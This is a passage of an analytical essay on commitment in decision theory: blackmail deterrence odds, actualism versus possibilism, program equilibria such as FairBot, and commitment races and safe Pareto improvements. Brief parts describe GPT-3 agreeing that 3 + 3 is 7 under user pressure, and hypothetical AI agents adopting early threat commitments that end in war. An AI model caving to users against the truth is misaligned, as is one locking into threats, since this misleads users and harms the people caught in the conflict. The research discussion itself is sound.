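An agent who expects to fail to follow the rule sometimes will stop at step 5. Suppose that, by Colin's prior, refusing tomorrow is worth 10 and paying is worth 4. If he is certain to refuse, the pill adds nothing. If he thinks he will refuse only 80% of the time, leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and he should be willing to give up as much as 1.2 for the pill. The theorems' assumptions exclude agents who, like Colin in the second case, have a reason to bind themselves in advance.

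### A blackmailer who knows the odds

The harm from a slip depends on how other people respond to the possibility of one. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 from Colin (the numbers are invented). Making the threat costs the blackmailer $5, and exposure would cost Colin $300. The blackmailer knows only how often Colin refuses, not what he will do on a given day, and always exposes anyone who refuses.

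If Colin refuses with probability *r*, a threat earns the blackmailer 100(1 − *r*) − 5 dollars on average, which is positive when *r* is below 0.95. If the blackmailer makes the threat, Colin loses 100(1 − *r*) + 300*r* = 100 + 200*r* dollars on average.

| How often Colin refuses | Blackmailer's average gain from a threat | Does he threaten? | Colin's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $95 | Yes | $100 |
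| 50% | $45 | Yes | $200 |
| 90% | $5 | Yes | $280 |
| 94% | $1 | Yes | $288 |
| 95% | $0 | No (assuming he needs a profit) | $0 |
| Always | −$5 | No | $0 |

Colin loses more the more often he refuses to pay, until he refuses 95% of the time and the threats stop. At 90% he loses $280, while someone who always pays loses $100, because Colin's refusals cost him money without deterring any threats.

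Colin has to refuse with a probability of at least 1 − *k*/*d*, where *k* is the cost of making the threat and *d* is the amount demanded. Against a blackmailer who spends $50 to demand $100, refusing half the time is enough. Against a program that spends a tenth of a cent on each email to demand the same amount, he would have to refuse at least 99,999 times in 100,000.

In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, partial adherence can earn a proportional share of the benefit. Suppose Omega asks Colin for $10 after heads, and after tails gives him $100 with a probability equal to the probability that he would have paid after heads. If he pays with probability *r*, his expected gain before the coin flip is 0.5 × 100*r* − 0.5 × 10*r* = 45*r* dollars. At 90%, his expected gain is $40.50 out of a possible $45, and each extra percentage point adds 45 cents.

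Blackmail can become more like this if blackmailers differ. Suppose that the cost of making a threat is spread evenly between $0 and $100 among them, and that Colin meets one at random. If he refuses with probability *r*, only a fraction 1 − *r* of them will find a threat worthwhile, so he loses (1 − *r*)(100 + 200*r*) dollars on average. That is $100 if he always pays, $112.50 if he refuses a quarter of the time, $100 again if he refuses half the time, and $28 if he refuses 90% of the time. So the first example doesn't show that refusing is useless unless Colin does it almost every time, because how reliable he needs to be depends on the blackmailers he might meet.

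Committing to a procedure also gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose Ruth and Colin each act on their conclusions 97% of the time and otherwise pay. Ruth's list already contains her conclusion, so she refuses 97% of the time, which deters the first blackmailer. Colin has to work out his conclusion first. If he gets it right 97% of the time, pays whenever he gets it wrong, and the two kinds of failure are independent, he refuses only 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 94% of the time, which is too low to deter the same blackmailer.

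### Professor Procrastinate

If Colin knows that he refuses only 90% of the time, it isn't obvious that he should still aim to refuse. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about such cases. The standard example, Professor Procrastinate, comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) in 1978.

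In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if he agreed, he would put them off and never write them.

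Possibilists hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Suppose that his failure is not certain, and that agreeing and writing the comments is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing but not writing them is worth 0. If he would write the comments with probability *p* after agreeing, the actualist values agreeing at 10*p* and holds that he should agree when *p* is above one half.

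Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, and their view seems to make inconsistent demands. Procrastinate ought to say no, but he also ought to say yes and then write, since that is the best thing he can do. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they answer that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, it would not be true that he ought to have said no. In a second passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. They think the right comparison depends on exactly which question one is asking.

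Critics of actualism usually object that it excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being the sort of person who wouldn't perform it. The usual objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result. Under possibilism, Procrastinate should agree even if the student would kill himself after getting no job. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write. They can also recommend telling him to decline, because good advice need not be true. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what you say. If lives depend on the child turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right.

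Colin's case is mostly about his own interest, and possibilism looks weaker in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Christopher Woodard in which Smith, who is afraid of flying, would buy a plane ticket and then not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her failure to board is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. The encyclopedia adds that intuitions about such cases are at best mixed, and cites McClennen and Gauthier, whose resolute planners would not let a predicted change of heart determine their plans.

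The same dispute arises over commitments. The philosopher Jennie Louise applies the two views to someone considering whether to commit to a life of sacrifice. A possibilist judges the commitment by the best that could come of it, and an actualist judges it by what the person would do after making it.

"What it would have been best to have committed to" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose Colin would always keep a commitment to pay but would keep a commitment to refuse only 90% of the time. If he assumes he would keep either commitment perfectly, refusing costs him nothing and paying costs $100, so under his rule he should refuse. If he considers what he would actually do after making each commitment, refusing costs $280, so he should pay. The formulas for cohesive theory and UDT evaluate each strategy as if the agent follows it, so they seem to give the first answer. But their defenders could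 get the second answer without changing the formulas, by describing Colin's options as *trying* to refuse and *trying* to pay and counting his failures among the facts about the world. They would then have to decide which failures to count this way. If Colin counts every lapse he can foresee, he will never hold himself to a higher standard than he already does.

A third view, securitism, limits an agent's relevant options to what she can ensure now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a set of acts securable if the agent could form some intention now and, if she did, would perform those acts. Procrastinate can't secure both agreeing and writing, because whatever he intends today, he won't write. If no intention Colin can form tonight would make him refuse reliably, reliable refusal isn't a relevant option for him tonight, though giving his sister control of his bank account may be.

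Timmerman also describes a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought", one of which is practical and takes a person's shortcomings into account. On this view, we could criticise Colin for being someone who gives way and still agree that, given that he is, he should pay. It seems to me a mistake to look for a single verdict here, and an advantage of the hybrid view is that it doesn't require one. However, it doesn't settle how hard Colin should work on his shortcomings.

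### The second best

Economists face a similar problem when a market can't meet all the conditions for efficiency. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that if one condition can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. In a standard example, a monopolist runs a polluting factory, and the government can't tax the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would restore one of the conditions for efficiency, but it would also increase output and therefore pollution, and people could end up worse off.

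Colin's policies can depend on one another in the same way. Suppose he owns some old letters that he values at $50, and they are the only thing the blackmailer can use against him. The ideal policy is to keep the letters and refuse all threats. If Colin refuses at least 95% of the time, the blackmailer leaves him alone and he can enjoy the letters. If he refuses only 90% of the time, keeping them is worth $50 − $280 = −$230, and he should burn them. An ideal agent would keep the letters, and Colin finds that part of her policy easy to copy, but if he copies it while refusing only 90% of the time, he ends up worse off than if he had burned them.

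The theorem allows that approximating an ideal sometimes helps, and Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) examines when it does, mainly for degrees of belief. Suppose Colin believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain and to degree 0.5 that it won't, although the two should add up to 1. One standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't).

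| Beliefs in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If Colin moves halfway to the coherent beliefs in the last row, he becomes more accurate whatever the weather. Cutting his belief in rain to 0.5 would also make him coherent, but it would raise his inaccuracy to 0.5 if it rained. Approximating an ideal therefore helps when its benefits come in degrees and the agent approaches it by a suitable route. Paying Omega more often meets both conditions, but refusing the first blackmailer more often fails the first, unless Colin can refuse more than 95% of the time.

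### Whether people can precommit at all

All this assumes that a commitment changes what Colin will do. Some participants in a LessWrong dispute denied this. The dispute began with the post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, which calls for a decision theory that can use information about the agent's own future decisions and notes that some philosophers think no such theory is possible. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision models should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. We normally measure someone's probability for an event by the odds at which she will bet on it. But if you offer Colin a large enough prize for refusing, he will refuse and collect it, so his bet doesn't show how likely he thought he was to refuse.

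That is a good point about an act Colin is choosing now, but it is less persuasive about one he will choose tomorrow. Spohn interpreted a remark such as "I'm unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter" as expressing a belief about the speaker's future situation, such as whether it will be warm. But Colin can know exactly what situation he will be in and still doubt that he will refuse.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn later changed his mind about Newcomb's problem. He argued that a causal decision theorist can rationally take only the large box, and drink Kavka's toxin, if her model represents how her own beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. One commenter objected that this takes precommitment for granted. The commenter argued that you still have to decide whether to follow through when the time comes, so your earlier commitment is "nothing more than a suggestion".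 For example, people who swear to do the dishes tomorrow often don't.

Another commenter replied that precommitment is trivially possible and wrote a short program to prove it. The program checks its memory for a decision about the present situation. If it finds one, it carries it out; otherwise, it runs its ordinary decision theory. The sceptic accepted that an AI might work like this but said that the claim was about humans. The program is also much closer to Ruth than to Colin, because it can only look up situations it has stored. To give it Colin's commitment, a programmer would have to replace the decision theory it falls back on.

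A third participant in *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* offered evidence from cycling. The rider set out to ride 100 miles but stopped at a place called Alderford until the fatigue had cleared enough for the original determination to overcome it. The sceptic answered that the rider had made the real decision at Alderford. Both descriptions fit the ride, but they differ over whether a commitment the agent could still abandon counts as a precommitment, which is the distinction between commitment and binding. The blackmailer doesn't need to settle that, because if Colin's resolution raises his rate of refusal from 50% to 97%, it deters blackmail even if he makes a fresh decision every time.

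The sceptic also suggested that if people can't precommit, rationality can't require them to, since "should" implies "can". This inference is weak for someone who keeps only some of her commitments, because it would excuse her from keeping all of them but not from trying to do better.

### Evidence from people

People can do better by forming an implementation intention, or if-then plan, a method psychologists have studied in great detail. The plan names a cue and a response, as in "if I finish breakfast, then I will take my pill." Experimenters typically compare people who form such a plan with people who have the same goal but no plan. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. If the results follow a bell curve, the average planner does better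 than about 61% of non-planners at the lower figure and about 75% at the higher one. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

This favours Ruth, because her resolution about blackmail has a recognisable cue and a definite response, and she can rehearse it. Colin could put his resolution into the same form ("if I have to decide something, then I will do what it would have been best to have committed to"), but the cue occurs all day and the response is a piece of reasoning. He may be wiser to work out in advance that the rule requires him to refuse blackmailers, and then form Ruth's plan.

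Commitment contracts change people's incentives instead. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with smokers in the Philippines. They offered a randomly chosen group a savings account in which smokers deposited their own money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. Smokers got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass at six months than the control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposit was at stake.

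If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 3/0.11 ≈ 27 percentage points. That is a large benefit when each additional success counts, as it does for smokers, but it would not usually raise someone's chance of success above a threshold of 95%. Nine in ten smokers turned the contract down, so an agent who would gain from binding herself may still not do it.

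The contract also depended on a test that could settle whether the smoker had kept her side, and no such test exists for whether Colin has departed from the best policy. Neither body of research measures how well people follow a decision theory or compares a list with a procedure for generating one. The participants were mostly trying to do things they thought good for them, such as giving up cigarettes. Nobody asked them to hand over money after losing a coin toss, or to act on a conclusion they had to derive on the spot. The results make it plausible that people keep specific commitments more reliably than general ones, but it is unknown how much of the gap would remain for someone who had practised Colin's way of thinking for years.

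### Measuring the strength of a commitment

How often someone keeps a commitment depends on how often she is tempted to break it, as well as on how committed she is. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes measuring the strength of a commitment by the conditions under which it fails. He gives the example of three vegans. One eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or to avoid being rude. Another eats it only when starving on a desert island, and a third would die rather than eat it.

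Fleig-Goldstein calls anything about an agent that impedes her performance a constraint, including hunger, fatigue and a poor memory. An agent is "resource-rational" if she does as well as anyone could under the same constraints. To test her commitment, an experimenter changes the constraints and checks whether she adapts and remains resource-rational. The constraints under which she fails to do so are the bounds of her commitment. Agent A is more strongly committed than agent B if A's bounds are a proper subset of B's, meaning that B fails under all of A's bounds and at least one more constraint.

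Suppose that Ruth pays blackmailers only when she is exhausted, and Colin pays when he is exhausted or hurried. Ruth's commitment is stronger, because Colin gives in under her condition and one more. If Colin paid only when hurried, neither agent's conditions would include the other's, and the measure wouldn't rank them. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, because he sees no general way to compare giving in to hunger with giving in to embarrassment. But a blackmailer can compare Ruth and Colin by how often each would pay. If Ruth is exhausted on 20% of days and Colin is hurried on 3%, the blackmailer will threaten Ruth and leave Colin alone. The measure describes the conditions under which an agent pays, and the blackmailer also needs to know how often they occur.

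It does help determine whether a lapse was a failure at all, which success rates can't show. Suppose two vegans both eat meat on the island. One thinks she is doing wrong, while the other's principles have always included an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that training in self-control, or a drug that increased grit, might lead the first to refuse the meat but wouldn't change what the second does. Giving Colin a night's sleep and an extra hour could similarly help show whether he broke his commitment by paying or had concluded that his rule permitted it.

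The paper is mainly about when we can hold AI systems responsible, and it applies the test to language models. If a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 would often agree, whereas its successor GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's answer as a real but limited commitment to the norms of arithmetic.

The test works well for arithmetic and veganism because an observer can easily tell whether the agent has got it right. To test Colin, the experimenter would have to know the best that anyone with his memory, time and upbringing could do at working out the ideal policy and acting on it. She could calculate this in the button game. For most of his decisions, however, she would face the same computation that Colin cannot do, so she could measure his adherence only to the parts of his commitment that someone had already turned into a list.

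## Whether other agents can rely on such a commitment

The driver in the desert faces much the same difficulty as an experimenter who tries to measure Colin's adherence. The driver wants to know whether Colin will pay him, but Colin has resolved only to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to, not specifically to pay the driver. A commitment influences other people only if they can tell what it requires, so the driver might leave Colin in the desert even if Colin were certain to pay.

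### Reading a list and predicting a procedure

If Ruth signs a note promising $1,000 for a lift, the driver only has to read it to know what she promised, and afterwards anyone can check whether she paid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call such commitments "ex post verifiable", because people can detect a breach by watching what the players do. One of their examples is disarmament, in which a player commits not to take certain actions.

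Colin can show the driver his rule, but the driver also needs to know Colin's prior to work out what the rule requires. Colin may not have worked this out himself, and until he does, he can't sincerely promise to pay, only to do whatever the rule turns out to require.

Suppose the trip would cost the driver $400, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that Colin's rule requires him to pay the $1,000. The expected value of giving Colin a lift is 0.3 × $1,000 − $400 = −$100, so the driver leaves without him. If the driver could find out what Colin would do, he would give the lift only when Colin would pay, making a $600 profit 30% of the time, or $180 on average. He therefore won't spend more than $180 worth of time finding out. If working it out would take $200 worth of time, he leaves Colin behind, even if Colin would have paid.

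The same goes for threats. Colin might refuse often enough to pass the 95% threshold for deterring the blackmailer described earlier, but a blackmailer who can't tell how often Colin refuses will act on his own estimate.

Observers can sometimes rely on an agent's record without understanding the rule, as the driver can if Colin has paid everyone who ever helped him. Records are less useful in new kinds of cases, where a procedure was supposed to be better than a list. The clarity of Ruth's list also has a drawback, because if the list doesn't cover drivers, the driver can see that.

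### Commitments written as programs

The strongest positive results concern computer programs that can read each other's source code. They use a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once, with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

You gain 1 by defecting whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both players defect. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game by having each player submit a program that takes the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

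Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. This is a commitment by list with a single entry, which is very easy to check but fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy runs.

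A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates unconditionally a small fraction of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies it. If that fraction is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about twenty steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why this fails with three players. Each program then has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, and the expected number of simulations grows exponentially.

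*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. The proof that they cooperate works even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

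1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. The formal system can itself prove step 2, since it only has to examine the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also kept the agent from crossing Troll Bridge, the system can therefore prove "A and B" itself, and both programs cooperate.

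### Programs with a limited search

Barasz and colleagues mostly treat FairBot as a logical formula with no limit on its search for proofs, so no real computer could run it. Critch proved a version of their result for limited reasoners. His FairBot_k checks every proof of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

He needed a version of Löb's theorem that takes account of the length of proofs. Write □ₙ p for "p has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number *k*. The theorem says:

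If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every *k*, then it proves p(k) for every *k* above some threshold.

Here *f*(*k*) is a length limit that must grow faster with *k* than the number of characters the system needs to verify a proof whose length is proportional to log *k*.

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication for all *k* at once from the code. That is the theorem's premise with *f*(*k*) = *k*, so two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

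The proof fits within the limit because most of it is the same for every limit *k*. If the general proof takes *N* characters, Critch estimates that applying it to a particular *k* takes about 2*N* + log₂ *k* characters, plus a constant. Critch doesn't calculate the real figures, but suppose *N* is 10,000 and the constant is negligible. With a limit of a million characters, the program needs a proof of about 20,020 characters and will find it. With a limit of 15,000, it would need about 20,014, which is over the limit, so the estimate doesn't guarantee that it will find a proof. If both programs' searches fail, both defect and get 1 each.

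Critch shows that two programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. Any two will do so if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, provided their limits on proof length are large and include an extra allowance for the length of the opponent's code. The formal system must also write numbers compactly, allow abbreviations and be able to verify each of its own proofs with a proof that isn't enormously longer. Critch thinks real theorem-proving software could meet these conditions.

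A limited program's default matters most when its search fails. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Suppose the opponent always defects. This is easy to prove, but not in ten characters, so if the program's proofs are limited to that length, it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot_k can't lose in this way, because it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

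Even experts predict these programs badly. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot_k does against itself, and that every one of them either gave the wrong answer at first or reached the right one by an invalid argument. If experts misjudge a program a few lines long when they know exactly how it works, the driver is unlikely to predict Colin correctly from a statement of his rule.

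### Recent extensions

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a form that a computer can check, and settled what happens when FairBot_k meets the generous program. FairBot_k defects and the generous program cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, and the same exchange turns any proof about them into another valid proof of the same length. The two must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet, and since nobody can exploit FairBot_k, it must be the one that defects. Two copies of the generous program both defect when the limit is large, because each finds a proof that the other will defect.

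Default behaviour is hard to predict because some programs cooperate only when a search fails. To predict this, an opponent has to prove that the search will fail, and that proof can be longer than any the search itself would examine. Consider a program that looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects. If every failed search had a proof of failure within the same limit, there would be a proof of up to *k* characters that this program defects, and the program would have found it. Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be in general.

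Colin also often acts by default, settling on an action because he has looked for a better one and found none. To be certain of his choice, an observer must establish that Colin's search will find nothing better, which may take more work than the search itself.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who see only part of each other's programs. If each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, players who don't randomise can sustain only equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Similarly, if Colin could show the driver one written rule and act on another, the driver would have no reason to expect payment on seeing it. In experiments with eight programs, greater transparency generally allowed more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges of very low transparency.

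Real agents are still some way from exchanging proofs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extended program equilibrium to players with private information, who can agree to reveal it only to those who reveal theirs. They described the abilities this requires as inaccessible to current systems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes having language models read an opponent's program and interpret it approximately. This avoids the search for proofs but loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because the model can misread the program.

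These results show that other agents can rely on some procedures. FairBot_k works out its response when it meets an opponent, and it can cooperate with programs its author never imagined. But its rule is narrow, and there are short proofs about its behaviour. Nobody has shown that there are short proofs about which commitment would have been best.

### Commitment races

Being predictable can also give an agent an unfair advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent moves first if she commits before learning the other's commitment, and the other learns of hers before making his own. This order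 need not match the order in clock time.

Suppose the earlier payoffs for Chicken apply to both drivers: 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other dares, and −10 for a crash. Each driver can either throw out the wheel now or wait and look at the other car. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each gets −0.5 on average. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver throws out the wheel now.

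Commit now: −10*c*

Wait: −*c* − 0.5(1 − *c*) = −0.5 − 0.5*c*

Committing is better when *c* is below 1/19, or about 5%. So a driver who thinks that others rarely commit this early should commit, and if both drivers think this, they will crash. With another minute's thought, each might have realised that the other was reasoning in the same way. But if one driver takes that minute, the other may throw out the wheel first.

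Kokotajlo's main example involves two artificial agents that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the first agent can use at most $50 of it. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $33.33 and the second $66.67. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands total $116.67, and years after making their commitments they go to war over the extra $16.67.

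Both agents would have gained by learning more before committing, but each had a reason to commit early, while it still knew too little to see the problem. Kokotajlo presents his claims as tentative and says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

### Whether a procedure removes the race

Colin seems to have an answer, because he hasn't committed to a particular share of the $100. He can learn about bargaining for years, meet the other agent and only then work out what his rule requires.

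Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, likewise treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment. If Colin is updateless, the prior he has when he adopts his rule already determines how he will respond to each opponent, and his later calculations only work out what that response is. He therefore has a reason to adopt the rule before he learns how stubborn other people are, so the race to commit first becomes a race to choose a procedure and prior.

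He could choose a procedure that depends more on what he learns. That would prevent some disasters, such as a war over two standards of fairness that both sides would have given up after more thought. But it brings back Soto's trade-off, since others could then influence him, for example by giving him new ideas.

Colin gains nothing by adopting his procedure first if others can't predict its output, because they can't adjust their behaviour to it. If they can predict that he will never back down, he gains as much as someone who has thrown out the steering wheel, and has the same reason to hurry. A procedure therefore weakens the race to commit first most when it influences others least. Procedures like FairBot_k's are exceptions, because they influence others by offering cooperation and leave them nothing to gain by committing first.

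Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless soon after he first heard of the idea. He writes that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

### Whether capable agents would avoid it

Yudkowsky thinks races to commit first happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who has committed. Suppose two people have to divide $10, and get nothing if they disagree. A sensible agent who considers $5 fair will accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to her demand earlier doesn't change this.

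The policy removes the incentive to be greedy only for agents who respond to incentives. DiGiovanni objects that others may have already committed to high demands, for the same reason that the fair agent committed to resisting them, and might refuse to reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power. In his view, they aren't being stupid, since the commitment may have looked good given their beliefs when they made it.

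How much this matters depends on the cost of disagreement. Suppose a fraction *q* of people always demand $9, and the rest demand whatever pays them best. An agent who accepts every demand gets $1 from everybody. An agent who follows Yudkowsky's policy gets about $5 from the people who respond to incentives. She accepts $9 demands about 5/9 of the time, so she averages about $0.56 from the people who always make them. She does better than the first agent as long as *q* is below 90%. But if each disagreement also costs her $100 and costs the other person nothing, she averages about −$43.89 against the people who always demand $9, and she does better only if *q* is below about 8%.

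Kokotajlo agrees that refusing to be exploited can lead to large losses if enough opponents are already committed to being nasty. But he is fairly hopeful, and expects artificial agents to handle these situations at least as well as people do. They could, for example, study how human cultures developed shared ideas of fairness, or put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until they had found a good way to bargain. Bullies also gain less when many agents resist them. He isn't confident that these considerations are enough, though, and treats the problem as one of his main priorities. Another participant in the discussion noted that many people give in to threats, and that artificial agents who learned from people might do the same. DiGiovanni adds that an agent can be very good at other problems without being good at this one.

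### Delaying the moment a commitment binds

One proposed remedy, the boomerang protocol, gives agents a last chance to withdraw a commitment. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent who registered later may make this decision depend on an earlier agent's decision, but not the other way round.

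Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to daring one second into the game, and Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. They would crash without the protocol, but it lets both see that Alice committed first. Alice decides to keep her commitment, and Bob decides to withdraw his if she keeps hers, so he swerves. In the protocol's example, each driver gets −100 for a crash, 10 for winning and −20 for swerving. An extra rule lets Bob offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20.

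Agents still race to register first, and Bob could dare anyway, hoping that Alice will back down. The protocol also fails if agents can easily commit elsewhere. Its proposer thinks the hardest part is persuading whoever runs the shared system to adopt the rules, and making outside commitments burdensome enough that agents don't prefer them. Agents might also cheat by announcing their decision early and paying a trusted go-between to submit it, or they might build a reputation for never withdrawing.

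The protocol suits Ruth better than Colin. Bob can see at once that he and Alice will crash if they both promise to dare. But if Alice had registered a commitment to do whatever an ideal rule recommends, he would have only a minute to work out what the rule recommends.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another remedy reduces the harm when agents' demands conflict, without changing those demands or requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, in 2022. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off no matter how they would have bargained originally.

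Suppose the drivers in Chicken can settle their dispute in a way that makes every loss a fifth as large, so that swerving costs 0.2 and a crash costs 2. Alice previously preferred to swerve if the probability *p* that her opponent was crazy was above 1/10. Daring is now worth −2*p* and swerving −0.2, so the threshold is still 1/10. She and her opponent have no reason to play differently, and neither is worse off than before, whatever happens.

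Sauerberg and Oesterheld study one way to arrange this, which they call a token game. The players first commit to taking particular real actions for each possible pair of announcements, then make their announcements, which have no effect in themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructs a token game for a version of Chicken. The result assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. Observers only have to check that the players take the actions listed for their announcements, without predicting how anyone will bargain. Colin could use his procedure to choose what to announce, and a short list would limit the harm if he chose badly.

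An agent can also protect herself with a surrogate goal, which is something she arranges to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what she originally valued. Ruth might give in to threats against a worthless token exactly as often as she would give in to threats of exposure. If destroying the token is slightly easier for a blackmailer than exposing her, he will threaten the token. He gets what he wants as often as before, but when he carries out the threat, Ruth loses nothing she originally cared about. This works only if he believes she will respond to both threats alike.

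Everyone gains from a safe Pareto improvement if their demands stay the same, but agents may demand more once disagreement is less harmful. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring an agent's demands to be the same as they would have been if the other side had refused to take part. An agent could meet this requirement and still cheat. She might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, although she would have demanded only 50% if she had known in advance that it wouldn't. To rule this out, the other side has to know what she would have done in a situation that never arose, which again requires predicting a procedure. Agents might also insist on different improvements and have to bargain over those. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but one condition is that agents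 can verify exactly how others would have responded to different commitments.

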